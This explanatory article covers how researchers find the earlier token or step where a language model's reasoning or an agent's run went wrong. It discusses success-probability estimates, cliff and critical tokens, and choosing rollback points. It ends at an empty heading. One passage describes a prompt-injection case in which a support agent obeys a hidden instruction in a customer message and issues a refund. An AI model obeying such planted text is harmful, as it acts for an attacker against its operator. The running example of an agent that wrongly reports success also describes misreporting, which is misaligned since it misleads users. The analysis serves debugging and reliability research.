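# Finding the earlier point where a language model's output went wrong

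## How an early choice can settle a later error

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model picks each one based on all the text before it. A mistake in the last line may therefore result from a choice made many lines earlier, where nothing looked wrong. Researchers have developed several ways to find that earlier point. Finding it makes rollback possible, which means returning the model to just before that point and letting it continue from there.

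### One token at a time

At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_v$ for the score of token $v$ and $T$ for a setting called the temperature,

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}.$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token. Between two candidates whose scores differ by 1, the software draws the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. In the limit of zero temperature, it always draws the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

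The prefix is all the text in the prompt and the output up to a given point. Ordinary generation never deletes a token from the prefix, so an early token keeps affecting the probabilities of later ones even if later text contradicts it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A model is asked who the British head of state is, and it begins by stating the current year. It then answers Queen Elizabeth if it wrote 2021 and King Charles if it wrote 2024. Once the year is written, the name is almost settled, so the model's near-total confidence in the name is little evidence of how open the question was a few words earlier.

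Because each token is drawn at random, one prefix can lead to many endings. A rollout is one continuation from a prefix to the end. Resampling means drawing new rollouts from a chosen prefix to see how often the outcome changes.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The full text of this reasoning, called the trace, becomes part of the prefix for the answer. Agents can also act by using tools. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* gives the definition "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format (a tool call), for instance to open a file or search a database. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prefix as text. The record of all these messages, calls and results is the agent's trajectory. Since an agent changes things outside its own text, returning it to an earlier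 step can require restoring a saved state as well as cutting the text short. A saved state is a copy of the files, database entries or open pages as they stood at that step.

### Success probability

The quantity that ties most of this research together is the success probability, here $V(t)$: the chance that a run ends in the correct outcome, given the prefix that ends at step $t$. Nobody can read it off the model directly. The usual estimate comes from sampling $N$ rollouts from the prefix, checking how each one ends, and taking the share that succeed:

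$$\hat V(t) = \frac{\text{number of correct rollouts}}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{V(t)\,(1-V(t))}{N}}.$$

With 64 rollouts and a true success probability of one half, the standard error is about 0.06, so an estimate can easily be off by 12 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated success probability from 64 rollouts at successive tokens of 1,610 mathematical traces. Even with several shortcuts, this took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors.

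$V(t)$ is a forecast and doesn't measure whether the text up to $t$ is true. It may be high for a prefix that contains an error, because the model usually goes on to fix errors of that kind, and it may be low for a flawless prefix because the rest of the problem is hard.

### The address example

Suppose an agent must change a customer's address, and two people on the customer list have the same name. The numbers below are made up.

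| Step | What the agent does | $V$ after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Has the instruction, has done nothing | 0.70 |
| 1 | Opens the customer list | 0.68 |
| 2 | Picks the wrong one of the two people | 0.25 |
| 3 | Reads that person's record without comparing the postcode | 0.22 |
| 4 | Overwrites the address | 0 |
| 5 | Reports success | 0 |

The user first sees the error at step 5, when the report arrives. The success probability had already fallen most of the way to zero at step 2, and it reached zero at step 4. Step 4 cannot be undone because, in this example, the database keeps no copy of the old address and the agent has no way to restore it.

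The value before a step is the average of the values after it, weighted by how likely the agent is to make each choice. So if picking the wrong person lowers $V$ from 0.68 to 0.25, some other choice must lead to a value above 0.68. Suppose the only other option is the right person, and picking them gives 0.90. Then the probability $p$ of picking the right person satisfies $0.90p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.68$, which makes $p$ about 0.66. This agent gets step 2 right about two times in three, so the wrong pick was an unlucky draw, and a second draw from the same prefix would probably go better.

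### How one error leads to the next

In 2023, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, by Zhang, Press and colleagues, gave the name "snowballing" to the way a model builds on its own mistakes. The paper tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions that needed several steps of working. The models nearly always answered before explaining, and GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered that it wasn't and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. In a separate session, it correctly rejected 13 as a factor. Over all the questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false supporting claims when they were presented in isolation, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Both models are now obsolete. Asking them to reason step by step removed most of the wrong answers, although an error in the reasoning could still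 lead to others.

An early wrong claim can steer the rest of an answer even when the model doesn't know the right one. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error dropped from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact worked just as well. The models got only 2 of the 111 facts right when asked for them on their own, so on these questions the early error was suppressing hardly any knowledge. The replacement may have broken a chain of elaboration, or some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that a new prefix made less likely; the results are consistent with both explanations. Rolling back to the early error and sampling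 again may therefore remove the later errors but replace the original falsehood with a new one.

Errors in unaltered text are also more common after earlier errors. In the reasoning traces behind *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a step went wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a faulty one. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked long factual answers claim by claim and found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in a larger one. The larger model still made fewer errors overall. After a supported claim, the rate of unsupported claims was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the factors above gives roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the risk after an error also fell with size, but by less. These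 counts can't show by themselves that one error causes the next, because a hard passage produces clusters of errors either way. Chakrabarti partly addresses this by looking only at responses that mix supported and unsupported claims, where the effect persists.

Editing the history gives firmer evidence of a link between errors. The simplest account of failure on long tasks assumes no such link. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the model never repairs a mistake, $t$ steps all succeed with probability $p^t$, which at $p = 0.99$ drops below one half after 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out this baseline and shows that $p$ can fall when earlier answers are wrong. The researchers had models keep a running sum over many turns, and rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors the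 history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, including models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model working without written reasoning, number records in a ledger, a task at which it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's history by ten, the model carried the offset forward in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The wrong customer record in the address example could spread in much the same way. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists a wrong ID among the small early errors that spread silently through an agent's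 later tool calls.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model judge each paragraph of a small model's mathematical traces. Over 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the trace, and the text that followed was usually coherent but wrong. The study also found that failed traces continue much longer after the first error, which makes the error appear earlier when its position is measured as a share of total length. The more useful result for rollback is that over 20% of the failed traces had at least one continuation from the last valid paragraph that reached the right answer.

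### Errors that the model repairs

An early error does not always decide the outcome. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories of agents working in browsers and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help, typically within two or three steps. In one case, an agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site, typed "SEA", recognised the problem one step later and went back. Newer models recovered more often. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Game-playing agents in *GTAGym* (2026) recovered less often, from 179 of 565 first errors within ten decisions.

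An airport code in the address bar is easy to see in the next screenshot, but the wrong person's record is hard to spot because it has the right name and looks like any other record. Averages over all kinds of error probably overstate how well the agent would handle the wrong record. Fixing only some errors also helps little. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they had fixed every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they had fixed some, about the same as when they had fixed none.

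Written reasoning can recover too. Ko and colleagues found a sharp fall in success probability in 358 traces, 32.4% of which still ended in the right answer. In one trace, the success probability $V$ fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to redo its arithmetic.

Experiments that plant errors may overstate how often a model reaches the right answer after a mistake. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the traces of reasoning models. On school-level problems, their DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though the written reasoning stayed wrong. When the errors were the model's own, a wrong trace led to a right answer in fewer than 2% of all problems, including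 the many with sound traces. Among faulty traces alone, the rate was at most one in nine, still far below the rate for planted errors. This is probably because a planted error is put into a problem the model can otherwise solve, while the model's own errors occur mostly on the kinds of problems it is weak at.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct an error much less often when it appears in their own output than when the same error appears in a user's message. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averages 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that appending the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3%. So models are often able to correct errors in their own output, and adding one token can be enough to make them do it.

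Success probability already accounts for recovery, since the rollouts include those in which the model corrects its error. In the address example, the 0.25 after step 2 is the fraction of rollouts in which the agent compares the postcode, sees that it has the wrong person and goes back to the list.

### Where to rewind

Researchers disagree about which step counts as the point where a run went wrong, and they look for it with different kinds of evidence. Some regenerate the text from each point and track the success probability. Others measure the model's confidence as it writes, or trace a wrong token back to the earlier text and internal states that produced it. For agents, they judge the recorded trajectory or re-run it with one step changed. Each method can identify a possible restore point, the prefix or saved state to which a rollback returns. Suppose someone stops the agent after step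 3. Going back to just before step 3 only raises $V$ from 0.22 to 0.25, because the wrong person is still in the prefix. Going back to just before step 2 raises it to 0.68. Starting over raises it to 0.70, but the extra 0.02 requires repeating one more step here and could take hours in a run of several hundred steps. After step 4, cutting the text back to any of these points is no longer enough, because someone also has to restore the address that the agent overwrote.

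## Definitions of the point where a run went wrong

Researchers use at least five definitions of the point where a run went wrong. In the address example, these definitions identify four different steps. The agent picks the wrong person at step 2 and overwrites the address at step 4. Its success probability $V$ starts at 0.70 and is 0.68, 0.25, 0.22, 0 and 0 after steps 1 to 5.

| Definition | Step in the address example |
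|---|---|
| The visible error | 5 |
| The largest statistically significant drop in $V$ | 2 |
| The earliest step whose correction recovers the outcome | 1 |
| The latest step at which choosing again still rescues the run | 4 |
| The step after which $V$ is zero | 4 |

### The visible error and the largest drop

The visible error is the first place where the output is plainly wrong to a reader or a checker, so its location depends on who or what is checking. For the user, who sees only the final report, it is step 5. A program that compared the database with the correct entries after every action would flag an error at step 4. A colleague who knew the right postcode and watched the screen might object at step 2.

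The second definition ignores what the text says and uses only $V$. Two neighbouring estimates of $V$ differ by chance even when nothing has changed, so the definition needs a margin for noise. Ko and colleagues call a token a cliff token if the drop in the estimate, $\Delta_t = \hat V(t-1) - \hat V(t)$, satisfies

$$\Delta_t > \tau + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat V(t-1)\,(1-\hat V(t-1))}{N} + \frac{\hat V(t)\,(1-\hat V(t))}{N}}.$$

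The square root is the standard error of the difference between two estimates from $N$ rollouts each, and 1.645 standard errors is the usual margin for a one-sided test at the 95% level. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, excludes drops too small to be of interest.

Suppose the values in the address example came from 64 rollouts per step. Steps 2 and 4 both pass, because the drop of 0.43 at step 2 exceeds its threshold of 0.23 and the drop of 0.22 at step 4 exceeds its threshold of 0.19. The drops at steps 1 and 3 are far below their thresholds. Taking the largest drop gives step 2, which is the trigger in this run. If $\tau$ were 0.2, step 4 would no longer pass.

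### The earliest step whose correction recovers the outcome

Research on failed agents mostly defines the point where a run went wrong by imagining a repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced this definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, along with Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which people marked the responsible step. A mistaken step is a "decisive error" if the run would succeed once that step was replaced with a correct action and the earlier steps were left unchanged. The run went wrong at the earliest decisive error. More recent work keeps this idea. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

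Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, turn it into a formula. For a failed run $\mathcal{T}$ with steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the root cause is step $k$, where

$$k = \min\{\, j : \text{there is a replacement } s'_j \text{ with } \mathbb{1}(R(\mathcal{T}, j, s'_j)) = 1 \,\}.$$

Here $R(\mathcal{T}, j, s'_j)$ is a new run that keeps everything before step $j$, replaces $s_j$ with $s'_j$, and resamples all later steps. The function $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the new run ends correctly.

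This formula gives step 1 in the address example, although nothing was wrong with opening the customer list. Suppose the replacement for step 1 opens the same list through a different menu. The agent then chooses again at step 2, picks the right person about two times in three, and succeeds in roughly 70% of the new runs. One success satisfies the formula, and three attempts produce at least one 97% of the time. The same happens in any failed run that had a fair chance of success at the start. The more attempts a researcher makes at each step, the earlier the step the formula identifies tends to be.

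The lucky success may not involve sound reasoning. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked $V$, which it calls the potential, along traces that ended in the right answer to competition mathematics problems. In 20% of the traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, $V$ stayed near zero until very late and then jumped. On inspection, the answers in these traces were nearly always guesses. No trace from the much larger Qwen3-32B had such a jump.

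The search procedure in HPFA avoids most of this trouble because it doesn't test every step. It samples a successful run of the same task, aligns it with the failed run, and tries repairs only where the two differ. If the two address runs share only their first step, opening the list, the first candidate is step 2. The answer depends on which successful run the procedure samples, so a run that began by searching for the postcode would make step 1 the first candidate.

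Who&When's definition excludes step 1 for a different reason, since opening the list is not a mistake. But read literally, the definition can count a harmless mistake as the decisive error, because after the correction the later actions are also "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If the agent had also misspelled the customer's name in a private note at step 1, with no effect on its later actions, then correcting the spelling and all the later actions would make the run succeed. The misspelling would therefore count as the decisive error.

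To close the gap, the definition should let a later action change only if the correction gives the agent a reason to change it, so that independent mistakes stay in the run. If the spelling were corrected, the agent would still pick the wrong person and fail, so the misspelling would no longer count as the point where the run went wrong. If step 2 were corrected, the agent would read and edit the right record.

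For a system that draws its tokens at random, holding the later choices fixed means using the same random draws in the original and changed runs, a technique called common random numbers. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which describes a tool for re-running agents from a chosen step, notes that this is hard with language models. Once one step differs, the later texts diverge, and an old draw may have no matching token to apply to.

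*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates the effect of what the agent reads from the effect of what it has done to its surroundings. Suppose a researcher corrects the agent's history after step 4 so that it shows the right person, but leaves the database unchanged. The agent then reads a history that doesn't match the damaged record, a combination that no real run would produce. To measure the whole effect of the wrong pick, the researcher has to return to a point before step 2 and restore the history and the database together.

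Several recent methods try to exclude harmless early steps. *ReCast* (2026) requires the replacement to be a "feasible corrective action", which helps if "corrective" means that the original step was wrong, but the method still reruns everything after that step. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a language model reads the failed run and judges whether a later step fixed each candidate mistake and whether an unbroken causal path leads from the mistake to the failure. The misspelling would fail the second test. But the model judges only by reading, without changing the step to see what happens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to this common practice of defining a cause by an experiment and then labelling it from a transcript. They argue that a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

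### The last chance and the point of no return

Shah's tool keeps the recorded actions before step $k$, resamples step $k$ from the same model, and lets the agent continue. When the original run failed, the share of new runs that succeed is an estimate of $V$ just before step $k$. For the five steps of the address example, the estimates are 0.70, 0.68, 0.25, 0.22 and 0. Step 1 has the largest effect because resampling it also resamples step 2.

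To get around this, Shah ignores the size of the effect and picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the commitment point, the last step at which choosing again could have changed the outcome. Here it is step 4, because an agent that chooses again there still has a 22% chance of comparing the postcode before it writes.

The weakness of the rule is that whether the interval excludes zero depends on how many rollouts the researcher runs. Suppose the database did keep the old address, and the agent had a 1% chance at step 5 of noticing its mistake and restoring it. With an ordinary bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, about four successes are enough to exclude zero, however many rollouts there are. A hundred rollouts from just before step 5 would produce one success on average, so the rule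 would nearly always give step 4. A thousand would produce about ten, and the answer would move to step 5 even though the agent is the same. Requiring a minimum chance of rescue, such as 10%, would keep the answer from moving later as the number of rollouts grows.

In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Shah argues that the tool call is the wrong step to blame because it follows mechanically from the decision. The rule selects the decision if the call follows it every time. If the agent decides to refund but doesn't make the call in one run out of twenty, then with enough rollouts the rule will select the call instead.

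*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fifth definition. A critical token is the first token in a wrong trace for which (1) all 64 rollouts from the prefix ending in it fail and (2) fewer than 5% of rollouts from each later prefix succeed. The second condition partly guards against all 64 rollouts failing by chance, which would happen 27% of the time if the true value of $V$ were 0.02.

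With unlimited rollouts, this definition and Shah's would always pick the same step, since the last step at which a failed run can still be rescued is also the step that takes $V$ to zero. The visible error is often in a different place. Lin and colleagues compared critical tokens with the error tokens that people had marked in 100 wrong traces on school-level problems and 100 on competition problems. The two differed in 65 of the school-level traces, with the critical token first in 33 and the error token first in 32. They differed in 87 of the competition traces, with the critical token first in 56. So a run can become unrecoverable before any visible error, or stay recoverable for a while after one.

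*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes this as the point where failure became "inevitable", and lists it separately from the reason for the failure. That word is too strong for a $V$ of zero, which applies only to one agent with its tools and remaining budget. For example, a clerk could still telephone the customer and ask for the old address.

A looser definition of commitment uses a threshold. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of every possible final answer at points along a trace. The trace commits at the first point from which one answer's probability stays above the threshold until the end. If we treat failure as a single answer in the address example, its probability is 0.30 at the start and 0.32, 0.75, 0.78 and 1 after the first four steps. The trace then commits to failure at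 step 4 with a threshold of 0.8, or at step 2 with a threshold of 0.7.

### How the changes in success probability add up

All the definitions except the visible error depend on how $V$ behaves along a run, and a short derivation places limits on that. As in the address example, the value before a step is the weighted average of the values after it, since every rollout must begin with one of the possible next tokens $v$:

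$$V(t) = \sum_v P(v \mid \text{prefix})\; V(\text{prefix} + v) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(t+1) \mid \text{prefix}\,].$$

The expected next value of $V$ under the model's own sampling therefore equals its current value. For an agent, this expectation also averages over the results its tools may return. A sequence with this property is a martingale. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives essentially the same proof for a single token, and *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to whole segments of reasoning. The property fails if the rollouts use a different model or temperature from the original run.

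At the end of a run, $V$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Adding up all the changes along the way cancels every value except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V(t) - V(t-1)\big) = V(T) - V(0).$$

*OPPO* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, calls this a budget identity. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form to split any numerical property of a finished text into contributions from its tokens. In a failed run, the changes in $V$ sum to minus its starting value. In the address example, the drops are 0.02, 0.43, 0.03 and 0.22, which total the starting value of 0.70. If $V$ had risen at some step, the drops would have totaled more than 0.70.

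The identity doesn't require any single drop to be large. Seventy steps that each lower $V$ by 0.01 also lower it by 0.70 in total, and none of them would come near the threshold for a cliff token. Such a run has no single point where it went wrong, so a method that always returns one step will return a more or less arbitrary one.

If the model could never do a task, $V$ starts at zero and stays there, so there is no drop to find. Ko and colleagues found no cliff tokens in 30 wrong traces by the very small model Llama-3.2-1B on a hard mathematics competition, because $V$ was below 0.05 throughout. If $V$ was zero from the start, Lin and colleagues' two conditions would select the first token of the trace, which doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues classify failures as "never discovered" if the right answer was never the most likely one, and as "escape"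 if it was the most likely at first but not later, as in the address example.

Large changes can't be common either. Yang and colleagues prove that the sum of the squared changes in a run, averaged over many runs, equals $V(0)\,(1-V(0))$, which is 0.21 for a starting value of 0.70. Each change of 0.2 or more adds at least 0.04 to the sum, so a run that starts at 0.70 contains on average at most about five such changes, regardless of its length.

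There is also a limit on how much one token can lower $V$. Suppose the model draws a token with probability $p$, and let $V_{\text{other}}$ be the average value after the alternatives. Then

$$V(t-1) - V(t) = (1-p)\,\big(V_{\text{other}} - V(t)\big) \le 1-p.$$

A token to which the model gave a probability of 99% can therefore lower $V$ by at most 0.01. Depending on the model, Ko and colleagues classify between 9% and 48% of cliff tokens as deterministic, meaning that the model gave the token a probability above 99%. But a drop has to be at least 0.18 to pass their test with 64 rollouts, so the measured drops at these tokens must be almost entirely sampling error, unless the rollouts used different settings from the original trace. Where $V$ stays at 0.5, sampling error alone makes about three tokens in a thousand pass the test.

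Selecting only the failed runs also changes the averages. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among runs that end correctly, the average $V$ never falls from one token to the next. The same proof, applied to failed runs, shows that their average $V$ never rises. Selecting failures therefore produces a downward slope even if every choice was reasonable. For example, when an agent has to guess the result of a coin toss and guesses wrong, its $V$ goes from 0.5 to 0, although better reasoning could not have prevented the wrong guess.

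### Cause, repair and blame

The definitions differ partly because people want different things from the answer. Someone looking for the cause wants a step that, if changed alone, would have changed the outcome. Steps 2, 3 and 4 all qualify. Step 3 does because comparing the postcode would have sent the agent back to the list. Choosing the earliest of them is a convention, and HPFA describes it as one. Zhang and colleagues also take the earliest in their formula, but they describe their annotators' task as selecting the most severe mistakes, which may not be the earliest. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the instructions to the judging model favour the earliest source of bad data, then add a tie-break in favour of the first step that blocked recovery. In the address example, the first criterion points to step 2 and the tie-break to step 4.

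The best place to repair a run depends on $V$ before each step and on how much work it takes to repeat the steps that follow. Suppose a checker detects every failure at the end, the system restores the database, and the agent retries from the same restore point until it succeeds. The average number of attempts is then $1/V$.

| Restore point | $V$ there | Steps per attempt | Average steps per success |
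|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 0.70 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Before step 2 | 0.68 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Before step 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 12.0 |
| Before step 4 | 0.22 | 2 | 9.1 |

Here the best restore point is just before the largest drop, but that changes if reading the record takes 50 steps instead of one. Going back to before step 2 then takes about 78 steps per success, while going back to before step 4 still takes 9. The wrong pick is still the origin of the failure, but leaving it in the prefix and relying on the agent to notice it takes fewer steps.

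A lasting repair may belong at a step where nothing went wrong. The developer could have the agent search by postcode at step 1 instead of opening the full list, so that it never has to choose between two people with the same name. Step 1, the answer under the third definition, is therefore quite a reasonable place to intervene, and is misleading only if taken as the cause of the failure.

A step is to blame if it was unreasonable given what the agent knew. If the customer list shows only names, the agent has to guess between two identical ones, and it can't be faulted much for guessing wrong as long as it checks afterwards. At step 3 it can see the postcode but carelessly doesn't compare it. This lowers $V$ by only 0.03, because the agent usually fails to compare postcodes and the value after step 2 already allows for that. For an agent that almost always compared them, $V$ would drop far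 more when it forgot. Looking for drops in $V$ is therefore a poor way to find an agent's habitual mistakes, although it works well for finding unlucky choices.

Some methods consider what was possible at the time. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at a given step and whether it would have turned the failure into a success. Meeting both conditions is not enough to establish blame. At step 2, a correct choice was feasible because the right person was on the list, but the agent had only names to go on and could not have known which one to choose.

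A training method can also penalise actions that made success more likely. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, describe a robot that drops a hammer, tries to pick it up again and runs out of time. A common method penalises every action in the failed run equally, including the attempts to recover. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues instead penalise actions only up to the last visible error from which the robot did not recover.

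## Experiments that regenerate text from each token

Researchers need estimates of $V$ before and after a drop in success probability to detect it. The most direct way to get them is to resample from every token of a finished text. Several groups have done this since 2024, mostly on questions with a known answer that software can check.

### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues built Forking Paths Analysis to test whether exchanging a single token can change how a text ends. The procedure has five steps:

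1. Have the model write one answer by greedy decoding. This text, the base path, stays fixed from here on.
2. At each position of the base path, list the tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them.
3. Put each of these tokens in turn at that position and sample 30 continuations.
4. Have a second model extract the final answer from every continuation. Combine the answers into one distribution for the position, giving each token a weight equal to its probability.
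5. Look for positions where this distribution changes abruptly.

Let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of final answers when token $w$ stands at position $t$. The combined distribution is then

$$o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{prefix})\; o_{t,w}.$$

The share of correct answers in $o_t$ is $V$ just before position $t$, apart from a small contribution from tokens below the 5% limit. The share in $o_{t,w}$ is $V$ just after the model writes $w$. The analysis therefore includes an estimate of success probability, but it also detects a switch from one wrong answer to another, which leaves $V$ unchanged. The paper's formula also multiplies each continuation by its probability. A plain average is the better estimate, because likely continuations already appear more often in a sample. Multiplying by probability would be right for a sum over all possible continuations.

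In the fifth step, the researchers reduce $o_t$ to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the text. They then fit straight-line segments to this series, allowing jumps between segments. A text counts as having a change point if the odds of at least one jump are above nine to one under the fitted model.

A second calculation concerns the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At each position, the researchers add up the probabilities of all alternatives that would shift the answers by a distance of more than 0.6. With two possible answers, that means moving at least 42 percentage points from one to the other. If this sum is $h(t)$, the chance of getting through the whole text without drawing such a token is

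$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - h(t)\big).$$

The paper prints the formula as one minus the product of the $h(t)$, which would be close to 1 for almost any long text. Its survival curves fall steadily as the text goes on, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

The experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now long obsolete, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Texts with a change point | Average $S(T)$ |
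|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (a yes/no puzzle) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (join the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (facts that need several steps) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (a story with one of two endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

The two measures can give different results. On CoinFlip, no base path had a change point, yet the model had an average 80% chance of sampling at least one token along the way that would have shifted its answer. A stable base path is therefore weak evidence that a second run would end the same way.

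One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Continuations from each of the first 33 tokens most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last. Here the trigger was also the first false statement, so a reader who knew the birthdays could have found it without resampling.

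Other forks are harder to explain. In a word problem about weekly electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both are wrong (the correct answer is $21), so going back to this fork would have done little good.

Some change points occur at the error itself rather than earlier in the text. On AQuA, MMLU and LastLetter, many change points came close to the end of the text. In one physics question, the model wrote an equation that evaluates to 8.9, the correct answer, and then wrote 9.8. It had given the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8 a probability of 29%, so the outcome wasn't settled until the model wrote the answer.

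### Pivotal tokens and critical tokens

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes pivotal token search, a procedure that needs fewer estimates, which Microsoft used to make training data for its Phi-4 model. The search estimates $V$ at the two ends of a text. If the values differ by less than a threshold, it discards the text. Otherwise it splits the text in two and treats each half the same way, until it has narrowed the change down to single tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens with one sharp change, about ten splits are enough, so the search can use about a dozen estimates instead of a thousand.

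The report's example is a mathematics problem that GPT-4o solves 31% of the time. The report estimates $V$ using 529 rollouts from every token and marks the tokens that change it by at least 0.2. The word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, raised $V$ sharply, and a later token with a probability of 0.12 lowered it again. Many other tokens were less probable than "negative" but barely changed $V$, so a low-probability token is often harmless.

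Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one of the report's examples, the model could clear an equation of fractions by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but this model reached the right answer more reliably when it cross-multiplied. A person checking the working would find no error at that step, but it may still be a good place to rewind to.

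Splitting can miss a drop in $V$ if $V$ recovers within the same segment. If $V$ goes from 0.7 to 0.2 and back to 0.7, the two ends match and the search discards everything between them. According to the report, the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if $V$ moves in nearly one direction throughout. Bachmann and colleagues tested for a similar property in correct solutions to competition problems, counting a trace as monotone if $V$ never fell by more than 0.1 from one measured point to the next. Depending on the model, between 15% and 45% of traces passed. Sampling error explains some of the failures. With the 128 rollouts they used, if $V$ stays near 0.5, the second of two estimates will be more than 0.1 below the first about one time in eighteen.

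Lin and colleagues ran the full calculation on failed traces to find critical tokens, where $V$ reaches zero and stays below 0.05. In their opening example, a model misreads a word problem and writes "owed". None of its continuations from there reach the right answer, but many do if it writes "paid" instead. They then went back to the critical tokens in 200 failed traces, blocked each one and made the model choose another. About 30% of single attempts succeeded, and in over 90% of the traces at least one of 64 attempts succeeded.

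If a rollback deletes the critical token without blocking it, the model can write it again. For example, if the model gave that token a probability of 80%, the token always leads to failure, and the alternatives lead to success 30% of the time, then deleting the token gives a 6% chance of success, compared with 30% if the rollback also blocks it.

To avoid the compute that rollouts require, Lin and colleagues also trained one copy of a model on correct traces and another on incorrect ones. A token is a candidate for a critical token if the second copy gives it a high probability and the first gives it a low one. They estimate that this takes 0.002% of the compute of resampling, but they count a training pass over a whole solution as equal to generating one token, and leave out the sampling that produced the training traces. For solutions of 150 tokens, correcting only the first of these problems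 raises the figure to about 0.3%, which is still a very large saving. The drawback is that comparing the two probabilities gives only a proxy for $V$, and the *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives this as a reason for estimating success directly.

### Cliff tokens

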